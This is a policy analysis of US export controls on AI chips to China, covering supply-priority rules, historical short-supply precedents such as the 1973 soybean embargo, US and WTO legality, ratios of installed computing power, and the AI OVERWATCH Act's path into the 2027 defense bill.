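Three days later, the department turned to promoting exports and invited groups of American companies to propose complete packages of AI technology for foreign customers under its American AI Exports Program, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). The November 2026 rule restored some licensing outside China, but its new country requirements concern smuggling risks in five countries, including Thailand, a US treaty ally. The license requirements Morrison Foerster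 lists do not cover ordinary sales to close allies such as Germany and Japan. Companies there can buy Nvidia's chips without promising to invest in American data centers, but have no guarantee of when the chips will arrive.

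## Have supply-priority rules been used for other goods, and are they lawful?

The US government has limited exports of soybeans, grain, crude oil and cedar logs to protect domestic supply. For decades, a general law let presidents restrict exports simply because a good was scarce. Congress repealed it in 2018, so BIS now defends the supply conditions in the January 2026 rule as a matter of national security. That justification is probably enough under US law but may not be under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, though no tribunal seems to have ruled on the question.

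### Scarcity as a ground for export controls

After the Second World War, the United States kept its wartime export controls largely because food, chemicals and raw materials were short around the world, according to Wallerstein and Snyder's *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy*. The Export Control Act of 1949 allowed controls on three grounds: shortages at home, foreign policy and national security. Controls based on shortages became known as "short supply" controls. New laws in 1969 and 1979 kept all three grounds.

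The U.S. Congress' *Export Administration Act of 1979* (1979) allowed export limits to protect the economy from "the excessive drain of scarce materials" and from inflation caused by foreign demand. It also set rules for particular goods:

- Most oil from the Alaska pipeline could go abroad only if the president found that exports would not reduce US petroleum supplies and Congress voted to approve them.
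- Exports of unprocessed red cedar logs from public land fell from 30 million board feet in the first year to 15 million, then 5 million, then zero.
- Industries that process scrap metal could petition for export controls, and the Commerce Department had to decide within about three and a half months.

The Alaska provision and the AI OVERWATCH Act both require an official finding about supply and give Congress a chance to respond. But Alaskan oil could not be exported unless Congress approved. Under the House version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, Congress would have to pass a resolution to stop a chip sale (Khawam, 2026, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*).

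The 1979 Act also let exporters ask for relief from hardship, and officials had to consider whether the exporter owned goods with no practicable domestic market. A similar clause in the GAIN AI Act could have let Nvidia export its stored H200s.

### Soybeans in 1973

The best-known short supply control, on soybeans, came after a poor anchovy catch off Peru led farmers who fed their animals fishmeal to switch to soybeans. By June 22, 1973, soybean futures were close to $13 a bushel, more than triple the price a year earlier. Popula's *Nixon and the Shoyu Shokku* (2018) reports that the Department of Agriculture expected only about two weeks' supply to remain by September 1.

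The Commerce Department stopped soybean exports on June 27. On July 2 it replaced the embargo with licenses to export 50 percent of the undelivered balance of each soybean contract, and 40 percent for soybean meal (Lipovsky, Grant and colleagues, *U.S. Embargoes on Agricultural Exports*, 1983). A Japanese importer that had ordered 10,000 tons of soybeans and received 4,000 could get 3,000 of the remaining 6,000. The department lifted all the controls on October 1, once a good harvest was assured.

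Officials had started collecting weekly reports of planned exports only two weeks before the embargo. The government then built a permanent reporting system for farm exports, but it did not solve the problem of measuring demand. *Agricultural Export Reporting Issues*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that the system had failed to provide reliable data or early warning of shortages.

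American buyers probably benefited slightly and briefly. CNN (2019) credits the embargo with creating a surplus and lowering consumer prices, but the government had also frozen retail prices that June, and the harvest was larger than expected. Either could explain much of the price relief.

Japan imported 97 percent of its soybeans, mostly from the United States, and the US government canceled contracts without consulting Japan. *Trade Conflicts and Long-Term Consequences* (Colussi, Coppess and colleagues, 2025) describes what followed. In 1974 Japan set up a development agency that began investing in soybean farming in Brazil's Cerrado, a savanna most people had considered unsuitable for large farms. The joint program ran for about 20 years and cost the two governments billions of dollars. The Cerrado now grows more than 60 percent of Brazil's soybeans. Brazil overtook the United States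 as a soybean exporter in 2013, and by 2024 it was exporting more than twice as much.

Yet Japan itself did not switch suppliers for at least a decade. Lipovsky and colleagues found that the US share of Japan's soybean imports rose from 88 percent in 1973 to 97 percent in 1982. Over roughly the same period, the US share of world exports of soybeans and soybean products fell from 80 percent to 61 percent.

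Brazil's own research agency and settlement policy also helped build its soybean industry, and Chinese demand later did much to enlarge the market, so a source quoted by CNN overstated the case in saying the embargo "created the Brazilian soybean industry." Colussi and colleagues also caution that correlation may not be causation. Still, the episode suggests that continued buying is poor evidence of lasting trust, because a customer with no alternative supplier may keep buying while it pays to develop one.

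### Grain for the Soviet Union

Grain sales to the Soviet Union are a closer match for chip sales to China, because the buyer was a military rival. In October 1974, with US stocks low, the president asked two companies to cancel contracts for 3.2 million tons of corn and wheat. In 1975, officials asked exporters to hold back further sales until the size of the American crop was known. The government made these requests without issuing an order under the export control law.

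The Soviet Union kept buying American grain, which Lipovsky and colleagues put at 63 percent of its grain imports in 1973, 45 percent in 1975 and 69 percent in 1979. In 1980, President Jimmy Carter restricted grain sales again, this time when American grain was plentiful, to punish the Soviet Union for invading Afghanistan. The US share then fell from 74 percent in the last crop year before the embargo to 19 percent in 1982/83, as Moscow signed long-term agreements with Canada, Argentina and Brazil.

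The 1980 embargo was longer and larger than the earlier pauses, so the motive may not explain the whole difference. Still, the pauses for scarcity seem to have done little lasting damage to sales. But the Soviet Union remembered them, and when it negotiated a new grain agreement in 1983, it insisted on dropping a clause that had let the United States stop sales when supplies were short. A Chinese company buying chips under a supply-priority rule would accept much the same clause.

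### Crude oil, 1975 to 2015

Congress ordered a ban on most crude oil exports in 1975, two years after the Arab oil embargo and while the government still controlled oil prices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Crude Oil Export Policy*. The ban did not end automatically when supplies recovered. It mattered little while US production was falling, but shale drilling roughly doubled production between 2009 and 2015, leaving producers with more oil than they could easily sell at home at world prices.

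The gain from the US ban on crude oil exports went to refiners. GAO's *Changing Crude Oil Markets* (2014) compared a US benchmark crude at $101 a barrel with a similar foreign one at $109. After Congress repealed the ban in December 2015, exports grew from less than half a million barrels a day to almost 3 million in 2019, and refiners' profit margins probably shrank, according to GAO's *Crude Oil Markets* (2020). The world market largely sets the price of gasoline, so refiners could not pass the higher cost of crude on to drivers, who had probably gained little from the ban.

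The same could happen with chips. If AI services sell for similar prices around the world, cheaper chips for American cloud companies might raise those companies' profits without lowering their customers' bills.

Chip rules might borrow their definition of a shortage from the law that replaced the ban on crude exports. Under the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, officials normally may not restrict these exports. One exception applies if exports have caused lasting shortages, or prices far above world levels, that have cost American jobs or are likely to. Officials can apply the price test without counting unfilled orders.

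### Natural gas in Australia

Since July 2017, Australia's government has had the power to limit exports of liquefied natural gas if it expects a domestic shortfall. In 2017 and 2022 it used the threat of limits to get promises from the three east coast exporters, including one close to a right of first refusal, under which they would offer uncontracted gas to Australian buyers before selling it abroad. In 2022 the competition regulator forecast a shortfall of 56 petajoules for the next year if the exporters sold all their spare gas overseas, and the exporters agreed to supply 157 petajoules more at home.

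The regulator could make such a forecast because a few companies supply the gas and demand changes fairly slowly. Demand for AI chips is much harder to predict.

### How chips differ

A good harvest ended the soybean shortage within months, but new memory factories take years to build. A supply-priority rule for chips would therefore stay strict for longer, and foreign buyers would have more time to switch to other suppliers.

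Foreign chip buyers would also have fewer alternative suppliers. Japan could help Brazilian farmers grow soybeans, a crop they already knew, but most countries cannot finance a new chip supplier in the same way because very few companies can design or make advanced AI chips. China, which has Huawei, is the exception.

Delaying a sale costs a chipmaker more than it costs an oil producer. Oil left in the ground can still be sold ten years later, but an H200 will probably lose most of its value as customers move to newer chips, even if a shortage slows the decline.

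Finally, the United States wanted Japan to have soybeans, and officials lifted the limits as soon as they could. Many supporters of chip controls would be glad if China never got the chips, so they would have reason to defend a supply-priority rule even after the shortage ended.

### Does US law still allow controls based on scarcity?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 does not list scarcity as a ground for export controls. Its policy section, in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, keeps the 1979 Act's military and foreign policy grounds almost word for word but omits the clause about scarce materials. Congress repealed the old short supply section at the same time.

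Some of the old rules remain in force because the 2018 Act let existing regulations continue. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 754.1 Introduction* describes short supply controls that are "not based on national security and foreign policy grounds". The rules cover a few goods, such as red cedar logs, and do not mention AI chips. They would be hard to read as a general power to create new short supply controls.

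The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not claim such a power. It issued the January 2026 rule under the 2018 Act and wrote that the rule's conditions "are intended to protect U.S. national security interests". Under that reasoning, lost foundry capacity matters when it would harm those interests, and a startup's long wait for chips would not be a sufficient reason by itself.

This justification would probably survive a challenge. BIS could refuse every H200 license on security grounds, so approving some with conditions is a milder use of the same power. The 2018 Act also says national security requires US leadership in technology and lists a stronger defense industrial base as one purpose of controls.

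The weakest part is the ban on "any delay" to American orders for any of the seller's advanced chips. It probably covers gaming chips, and a late shipment of those has little to do with security. A chipmaker could also argue that the Act directs officials to keep American companies competitive abroad and to use their authority "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" it lists. But courts would be unlikely to consider many of these arguments. Congress exempted export control rules from the usual requirements for public comment, and Wallerstein and Snyder describe the rulemaking as virtually immune from judicial review since 1949. Nvidia also has little reason to sue, because it needs BIS to approve its licenses.

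A rule that put American buyers ahead of German ones would be harder to defend under the 2018 Act, because BIS would have to explain how chips in Germany threaten the United States. The administration might try the Defense Production Act instead. In April 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used that law to hold back exports of masks and gloves while it decided whether Americans needed them.

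Congress can avoid the problem by passing a new law. The Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce, and Khawam notes that the president's authority over these exports comes from statutes. The GAIN AI Act could therefore have openly used scarcity as grounds for restricting exports, as the 1979 Act did.

### What do WTO rules say?

Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main treaty on goods, allows export taxes but bans other export restrictions, including quotas and restrictive licenses. The 50 percent cap limits quantity, so the ban almost certainly covers it.

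A right of first refusal probably counts as an export restriction too. In 1988 a GATT panel ruled on chip export controls that Japan had adopted after an agreement with the United States. The panel found that government pressure on companies not to export chips below cost was a restriction, even without a binding order, and that license delays of up to three months were also a restriction. The GAIN AI Act's waiting periods of three to six weeks are shorter but work similarly. No tribunal has ruled on a right of first refusal for domestic chip buyers.

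#### The exception for shortages

Article XI permits export limits "temporarily applied to prevent or relieve critical shortages" of food or other essential products. In the leading case, the United States and other countries challenged China's limits on exports of bauxite, a mineral used in steelmaking. The WTO's Appellate Body confirmed in 2012 that the exception covers only measures that meet a temporary need. China lost because its limits had lasted for years with no sign of ending.

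AI chips might well qualify as essential, since a product that industry depends on can count as essential. The other requirements are harder to meet. The January 2026 rule has no end date, and its cap applies even when chips are plentiful. A tribunal would also have to decide whether a shortage is "critical" when the largest buyers get more chips every year but want still more.

The rule's focus on China is also a problem. Article XIII generally requires a country that limits exports to treat its trading partners alike. If Americans are short of chips, a shipment to Germany hurts them as much as a shipment to China, but the rule limits only shipments to China. Another exception, in Article XX, covers goods in short supply but requires that all members get an "equitable share" of the world's supply, which is hard to reconcile with serving Americans first and China last.

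#### The exception for security

The United States would therefore rely mainly on Article XXI, which lets a country take action "it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances. These circumstances include war or another "emergency in international relations", and trade in goods that directly or indirectly supply a military.

The US government has long argued that each country judges for itself whether the security exception applies, but WTO panels have disagreed. In 2019, a panel accepted Russia's restrictions on goods crossing its territory from Ukraine, but only after checking that an emergency existed and that the restrictions had a plausible connection to it. In 2022, panels rejected the US security defense of its steel and aluminum tariffs because the tensions it cited were not serious enough.

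Chips are more closely connected to military power than most steel is, so the United States would have a better case. It is still undecided whether rivalry with China, without armed conflict, amounts to an emergency, and whether selling chips to a company such as Alibaba indirectly supplies the Chinese military.

A supply condition may weaken the security defense. China could ask why an H200 is too dangerous to export while an American customer is waiting but safe to export once that customer has been served. The United States could answer that it is protecting its lead in computing power. That answer fits the 50 percent cap fairly well but would fit the GAIN AI Act less well, because the Act's sponsors justified it partly by the long waits facing American startups and universities, which sounds like ordinary economic protection.

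China filed a WTO complaint about US chip controls in December 2022, before any of the supply-priority rules existed, but no panel appears to have ruled on it. Even a Chinese victory might change little, because the losing side can block a ruling by appealing it to the Appellate Body, which has not had enough members to hear cases since 2019. The United States did this with the steel decisions.

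## Does serving domestic buyers first protect national security?

A supply-priority rule protects the US lead in computing power only while chips are scarce, because it stops limiting exports once factories can meet American demand. Even during a shortage, most of the protection comes from China getting fewer chips, and only a little from Americans getting more.

The AI OVERWATCH Act tries to address this weakness. It would ban sales of the most powerful chips to China regardless of supply, and require officials to certify that sales of weaker ones do no harm. A version is in the defense bill that House and Senate negotiators released on December 8, 2026. Congress had not passed that bill by December 9.

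### A delay is not a limit

A supply condition can make a Chinese laboratory wait for H200s until American customers have their chips, but the delay does not make the H200s any less capable. People who want tighter controls therefore object that the condition only postpones a sale they consider dangerous at any time.

Waiting sets the laboratory back, because its models come out later and American companies have moved to better hardware by then. But chips stay useful for years. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) note in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* that DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips imported before the United States tightened its controls in 2023.

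The condition also stops blocking exports once production catches up with domestic demand. Chipmakers can then sell their surplus to China, where the chips would be just as useful to the military as during the shortage.

The Biden administration rejected the idea that any chips were surplus in this sense. Phillips-Robins and Tan write that before 2022, US officials generally tried to stay one or two generations ahead of China in key technologies. In 2022, national security adviser Jake Sullivan said the United States would instead "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. Sullivan called President Trump's decision to approve the H200 for export in December 2025 "nuts", according to Phillips-Robins. Serving American buyers first would probably not have changed his view.

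Other critics worry about ways China could catch up that a supply condition wouldn't stop, even if American customers got every chip they ordered. In June 2026 a coalition asked Congress for tighter chip controls. The *NDAA AI Export Controls Coalition Letter* (2026), from the Washington advocacy group FDD Action, calls America's lead "real but fragile". Announcing the letter, Alexandria Paolozzi Moore of FDD Action (2026) said China was closing the gap through smuggling, remote access to foreign data centers, "distillation attacks" (training a model on the answers of a better one) and its own chip production.

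Supply conditions may also make allies less willing to cooperate on export controls. The United States has pressed Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan to give up business with China, arguing that their collective security depends on it. Phillips-Robins expects them to question that sacrifice if Washington sells H200s. They would have even more reason to question it if Washington sold the chips whenever American companies had enough.

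### How much does a chip kept at home add to the US lead?

Supporters can reply that during a shortage, the rule both adds a chip to American computing power and keeps it from China. Both effects are real, but the second is proportionally much larger because China has much less computing power to begin with.

To illustrate the difference with round numbers, suppose that after a year without exports, the United States had as much computing power as 10 million H200s and China as much as 1 million. The American figure is roughly what earlier estimates imply. American customers had bought about 3.7 million Hopper chips, and three-quarters of the reported backlog of 3.6 million Blackwells would equal another 6.2 million H200s. The American figure is probably low because it leaves out chips made for Google and Amazon.

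Exporting H200s from storage adds to China's total and takes nothing from America's. Making new H200s also uses up scarce memory. By the calculation used for B200s earlier, every 100,000 new H200s would cost American users about 56,000 B200s, which have the computing power of 128,000 H200s. For 2 million exported chips, the lead becomes:

From storage: 10 million ÷ (1 million + 2 million) ≈ 3.3

Newly made: (10 million − 2.6 million) ÷ (1 million + 2 million) ≈ 2.5

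| H200s exported to China | US lead if the chips come from storage | US lead if making them takes memory from B200s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 120,000 (about what Nvidia sold by October 2026) | 8.9 to 1 | 8.8 to 1 |
| 200,000 | 8.3 to 1 | 8.1 to 1 |
| 850,000 (the estimated 50 percent cap) | 5.4 to 1 | 4.8 to 1 |
| 2 million | 3.3 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |

Sending 850,000 newly made chips to China reduces the American lead by 5.2 points, 4.6 of which come from China's gain alone. If chips became plentiful and the same number went to China without reducing the American supply, almost nine-tenths of that drop would remain.

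So the reply is right about shortages, but mainly because a strict supply condition then works much like a ban on new chips. The condition works less well for stored H200s, which could go to China during a shortage without delaying any American orders.

#### The Institute for Progress estimates

The best-known estimate of what unlimited sales would do comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), and Phillips-Robins cited it in December 2025. According to the estimate, China would probably buy more than 2 million chips over the next year, and the US advantage in installed computing power would shrink from more than 10 times to between 1.2 and 5 times.

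That is a very wide range. At 5 times, American companies would still be far ahead. At 1.2, the two countries would be nearly level. Phillips-Robins does not give IFP's assumptions, but the arithmetic above shows how much depends on the size of the American stock. If the lead starts at 10 to 1 and China gets 2 million H200s:

- The lead falls to 5 if the United States has the equivalent of 20 million H200s and the exports come from storage.
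- It falls to 1.2 if the United States has only 5.6 million and all the exports are newly made from scarce memory.

Hopper chips already sold and Blackwells on order add up to nearly twice that lower figure. So the bottom of IFP's range looks too low for H200s alone, unless China also got many chips from other sources or IFP assumed sales of stronger chips.

In April 2026 Phillips-Robins and Tan estimated the actual ratio at between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1. Licensed sales since then have been too small to change it much. Some of the roughly 120,000 H200s probably replaced chips that Chinese companies would otherwise have smuggled or rented abroad, as Phillips-Robins had predicted for sales of this size. But Nvidia shipped far more chips to China in the first half of 2026 than its licensed sales account for, and nobody has said publicly what most of them were. If many were powerful, the lead could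 be smaller than the licensed sales suggest.

#### Is the ratio the right thing to measure?

A country's total computing power matters because companies need it for much more than training one model. They use it to serve customers and try out new methods, and Phillips-Robins reports that OpenAI used most of its computing power for research in 2024. Better products then bring in money for more chips, so a lead can grow by itself.

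For some dangers, though, the ratio matters less than the number of chips China has. The largest models are trained on tens or hundreds of thousands of the latest chips, according to Phillips-Robins. H200s are older, but 120,000 of them in one place would be a very large cluster, and a laboratory that used it to build a model for cyberattacks would not need to match America's total. A 9-to-1 lead therefore offers little reassurance to someone mainly worried about such a project, but more to someone worried about who sells AI services to the world.

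### Do other compromises do better?

Several other proposals would let some chips go to China. They can be judged the same way, by whether they limit what China can do with the chips and whether that limit still holds when supply exceeds domestic demand.

#### Matching the quality of China's own chips

In a 2025 letter, Representative John Moolenaar proposed tying US exports to the quality of chips that China makes itself. Phillips-Robins and Tan developed a similar idea in the newsletter AI Frontiers. They would let American companies sell chips that match the latest ones widely available from Chinese makers. Nvidia could then compete with Huawei, but Chinese AI developers would not automatically benefit when Nvidia's designs improved.

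The H200 would not have qualified in April 2026, because it had about 32 percent more processing power and 50 percent more memory bandwidth than Huawei's best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C. By late 2026 analysts considered Huawei's Ascend 950 series roughly comparable to the H200 by some measures, although Huawei had predicted that it would not match the H200 until late 2027. Officials would have to choose which measure counts, and their choice could decide whether Nvidia may sell hundreds of thousands of H200s.

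Phillips-Robins and Tan would count only chips that China can make in commercial quantities, so that a company could not raise the limit by showing off a prototype. Huawei might instead try to lower the limit by understating what its chips can do, because it benefits when American chips stay out of China.

A limit on chip quality stays in force however many chips the factories make. But it doesn't restrict how many are exported, and a million chips at the level of the 910C would still add about as much computing power as 750,000 H200s. Phillips-Robins and Tan therefore combine it with a limit on the number of chips.

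#### A minimum ratio of computing power

Phillips-Robins and Tan suggest a limit that keeps total American computing power at perhaps 8 or 9 times China's. Moolenaar wants a stricter rule, under which officials would stop approving sales whenever the lead fell below 10 to 1 and could resume when it recovered.

This addresses the security objection much more directly than a supply condition, but the figures are hard to get. If the United States has the equivalent of 10 million H200s, an 8-to-1 minimum allows China 1.25 million in total. How many more China may buy depends on what it already has:

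| Actual lead before the sales | China's existing stock, in H200s | Room under an 8-to-1 minimum | Room under a 10-to-1 minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | about 1.11 million | about 140,000 | None |
| 12 to 1 | about 830,000 | about 420,000 | about 170,000 |

The choice among published estimates of the current ratio can therefore triple the allowance or determine whether there is one at all. Estimates of China's output vary even more. Phillips-Robins and Tan report that the Trump administration thought Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000. IDC later counted just over 300,000 Huawei chips shipped in the first half of that year, so the administration's figure was probably too low, although Huawei may have made some of those chips earlier.

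Moolenaar suggested that the intelligence agencies estimate the ratio every year. Phillips-Robins and Tan doubt that the agencies are suited to commercial work, and point out that one bad estimate would affect a whole year of orders. Officials could not easily undo the mistake, because the chips would keep working in China. That seems a good reason to set the minimum above the lead that officials want to keep, even though this would mean losing some sales.

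The January 2026 rule's 50 percent cap is also a ratio, but it applies to a single chip. Phillips-Robins and Tan consider the cap too generous and say it could permit as many as 2 million sales. That is well above the 850,000 that the Center for a New American Security calculated for the H200. It is closer to what the rule would allow if Nvidia could count all its Hopper chips together.

The warning against using the same percentage for stronger chips is better supported. If 2.7 million Blackwells went to American customers, a 50 percent cap would let China buy 1.35 million. Those would have the computing power of about 3.1 million H200s, and a 10-to-1 American lead would fall to about 2.5 to 1.

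#### A fixed number of chips

A quota needs no estimate of demand or of China's computing power. Phillips-Robins thought in December 2025 that the United States would probably keep a large advantage if the administration approved only a couple of hundred thousand H200s. In the table above, that many chips would leave the U.S. lead at more than 8 to 1.

The government can already do this through licenses. The Commerce Department can set the number of chips and an expiry date in each license, and it can revoke the license. Phillips-Robins cites chip sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as a precedent. In May 2025 President Trump announced partnerships involving millions of chips, but the first approvals took six months and covered only 35,000.

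Phillips-Robins also suggests holding back approvals until China makes concessions, for example on shipments of rare earths. The United States could gain from this, but the quota would become a subject of trade negotiations. Officials who had chosen 200,000 on security grounds might come under pressure to offer 400,000 for a good deal on minerals. Congress could prevent this by setting the number in law, though a number suited to 2026 could soon be out of date.

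#### A share of the revenue

The government's 25 percent share of H200 sales does not limit how powerful the chips are or how many can be sold. If 100,000 H200s sell for $27,000 each, the Treasury receives $675 million, and China gets the same computing power as it would without the charge.

A charge can reduce sales if it raises the price enough, but given the resale prices in mainland China, it probably didn't reduce them much in 2026. The money could in principle pay for American computing power, but $675 million would buy only about 20,000 H200s at American online prices, and during a shortage other buyers would have to go without those chips. A revenue share also gives the government a financial reason to approve more sales.

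| Compromise | Limits the power of each chip | Limits the number of chips | Works when chips are plentiful | Figures officials need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay or backlog at home | No | In a shortage | No | American orders and production plans |
| 50 percent cap on one chip | No | Yes | Yes | Shipments of that chip |
| Matching China's own chips | Yes | No | Yes | Performance and output of Chinese chips |
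| Minimum ratio of computing power | No | Yes | Yes | Installed computing power in both countries |
| Fixed quota | No | Yes | Yes | Exports |
| Revenue share | No | Only through the price | Only through the price | Sales revenue |

A quota is the easiest of these to enforce, and a ratio comes closest to what most of the proposals are meant to protect. A supply condition can still help American customers under a quota or a ratio, but it is a poor replacement for either.

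### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Jim Banks, who sponsored the GAIN AI Act in 2025, introduced S. 4456 in the U.S. Senate on April 30, 2026, with Elizabeth Warren and four other senators from both parties. The bill considers a chip's power separately from the effect of exporting it. It bans exports of the strongest chips and sets up a review for the rest.

#### Which chips may be sold at all?

The bill's general category, "covered" chips, has roughly the same technical limits as the GAIN AI Act and includes the H200. Exporters would need a license to send one to any company located in a country of concern or owned by a parent company there. An H200 for Alibaba's data center in Singapore would therefore need a license. The bill names China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia as countries of concern, and the Secretary of State could add others from the arms-embargo list.

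BIS would have to deny every license for a class of "restricted" chips within this category. A chip is restricted if it has a TPP of at least 21,000, which covers the B200. For chips that first went on sale after January 1, 2026, a TPP of 4,800 is enough.

As a result, Nvidia could apply to sell China the H200, with a TPP of about 15,800, but not a new chip half as powerful. The probable aim is to stop chipmakers from designing products for the Chinese market that fall just below the ceiling, as Nvidia did with the A800, H800 and H20. The supply of H200s will eventually run out, and the bill would allow few chips to replace them.

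Chips that a company neither designs nor markets for data centers are exempt. The exemption could cover the 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards that Chinese companies reportedly ordered in 2026, depending on how BIS judges Nvidia's marketing.

#### What officials would certify

At least 30 days before approving a license for a covered chip, BIS would have to send the application and proposed license to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee. For files sent between July 10 and September 7, when Congress is usually away for part of the time, the period is 60 days. Officials would have to certify, with their analysis attached, that:

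- the buyer does not and will not support the military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities of a country of concern, and the government can verify and enforce this
- the license will not harm the US defense industrial base, including the availability to US persons of covered chips and major components such as high-bandwidth memory
- it will not harm the US advantage in total installed computing power over the buyer's country
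- it will not harm national security.

The condition on installed computing power answers the objection that supply rules stop restricting exports when chips are plentiful. If a seller applied to send 10,000 stored H200s to a Chinese cloud company and no American buyer wanted them, officials could certify that the sale would not hurt American supply. But in the earlier example, the chips would raise China's total from 1 million to 1.01 million and reduce the US lead from 10 times to about 9.9 times. Under a literal reading of the condition, that is an adverse effect on the American advantage, so officials could not certify the sale.

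The bill sets no minimum size for a harmful effect. Under a strict reading, almost any sale to a data center in China would fail the condition, making it in effect a ban. Officials who wanted to approve a sale could argue that a lead of 9.9 to 1 is as secure as one of 10 to 1, or that the buyer would otherwise have used smuggled or Huawei chips, and they would also decide whether to accept that argument.

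The condition also counts only computing power installed within the country. Chips for Alibaba's Singapore data center would not add to the total in China, so they could meet this condition even though a Chinese company would be using them.

Having officials certify is better in some ways than relying on sellers, because officials can demand figures from several companies and have no sales target. But an official who makes a generous forecast risks mainly criticism at a hearing, whereas a seller could be penalized for lying about its orders. The analysis attached to the certification would matter more than the certification itself, because Congress could check it.

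#### Could Congress stop a sale?

S. 4456 gives Congress time to object but no special procedure for blocking a license. Representative Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, proposed such a procedure in June 2026 in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The amendment contains nearly the same certifications as S. 4456, and would block a license if Congress enacted a joint resolution against it within the 30 days.

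A joint resolution needs the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. A president whose administration had just approved a sale would probably not sign. The 30 days would therefore serve mainly to alert lawmakers to a sale and put pressure on officials, as they would under the Senate bill.

#### The temporary ban

S. 4456 would cancel all existing licenses to export covered chips to countries of concern as soon as it became law. By late October 2026, Nvidia had sold at most about a third of the H200s that BIS had approved by July, and the bill would end permission to sell the rest.

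BIS would also have to deny every new application within one business day, until 14 days after the Commerce Department gave Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". The strategy would have to include an assessment of whether China would reduce its efforts to make its own chips if it could buy American ones. This is the main factual dispute between supporters of exports, such as David Sacks, and their critics.

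The bill sets no deadline for the strategy, so the Commerce Department would control how long the temporary ban lasts. An administration that wanted to resume sales could finish the strategy in a few weeks, and one that opposed them could leave it unfinished.

### Into the 2027 defense bill

The GAIN AI Act failed partly because only the Senate's defense bill included it. The AI OVERWATCH Act had early support in both chambers. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version 42 to 2 on January 21, 2026, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank.

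In July, Senate leaders put the Act and two related measures into their defense bill. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), a news report republished on the senator's website, says the leaders shortened the ban on the most advanced chips from two years to 18 months. S. 4456 itself had set no end date for that ban. The report also describes significant opposition in the technology industry to all three measures.

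Three conservative groups, American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action, then wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson in August to press the House to keep the measures, according to *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that on December 3, shortly before the hearing with Jensen Huang, Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to include them.

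Banks also cited public opinion. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reports a Reagan Institute survey in which 57 percent of Americans supported strict limits on selling China the most advanced AI chips and 36 percent opposed them. This result supports the ban on Blackwells more than any rule for H200s, which are no longer among the most advanced chips.

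#### What the negotiated text does

The negotiated bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated December 8. Banks's office describes its chip provisions in WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026):

- The ban on exporting the most advanced chips to countries of concern would last at least 18 months.
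- Before licensing less advanced chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify that the exports will not undermine US supply or divert foundry capacity anywhere in the world.
- It would also have to certify that the exports will not violate existing controls on users and uses, or give unauthorized parties remote access.
- Each export would need its own license, with no blanket approvals.
- The department would still have to write the strategy for winning the AI race.

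The supply certification therefore remains, and its reference to foundry capacity brings it closer to the January 2026 rule. But officials would now have to make the statement to Congress. According to Faisal, Congress would have 30 days to block a license.

Banks's list of key provisions does not include the certification about installed computing power. If the negotiators dropped it, the review of H200s would again depend largely on whether Americans are short of chips, and the objection about plentiful supply would fully apply. The outright ban would limit the damage for stronger chips only while it lasts. It is guaranteed for 18 months, which will end around June 2028 if the bill becomes law in December 2026.

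The Act would have little immediate effect on sales, because BIS already refuses licenses for Blackwells and Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s to China. It would matter more because it would take a decision away from the president. In December 2025 Trump was able to allow H200 sales by announcing a change of policy, but under the Act, allowing Blackwell sales during the ban would require a new law.

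The two related measures address some of the ways China could still get chips under a supply condition. Faisal reports that the Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for exported advanced chips, to catch smuggling. The MATCH Act would slow the growth of China's own production by restricting sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from companies such as ASML in the Netherlands. Phillips-Robins had argued that if the United States wanted to weaken Chinese chipmakers by letting Nvidia compete for their customers, it should also restrict this equipment.

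The House Rules Committee was due to take up the defense bill on December 9, before final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the controls within days, although some people feared that leaders would tie the bill to a dispute over government funding. Until the president signs the bill, the January 2026 rule remains in force, and sellers rather than officials certify that American customers come first.
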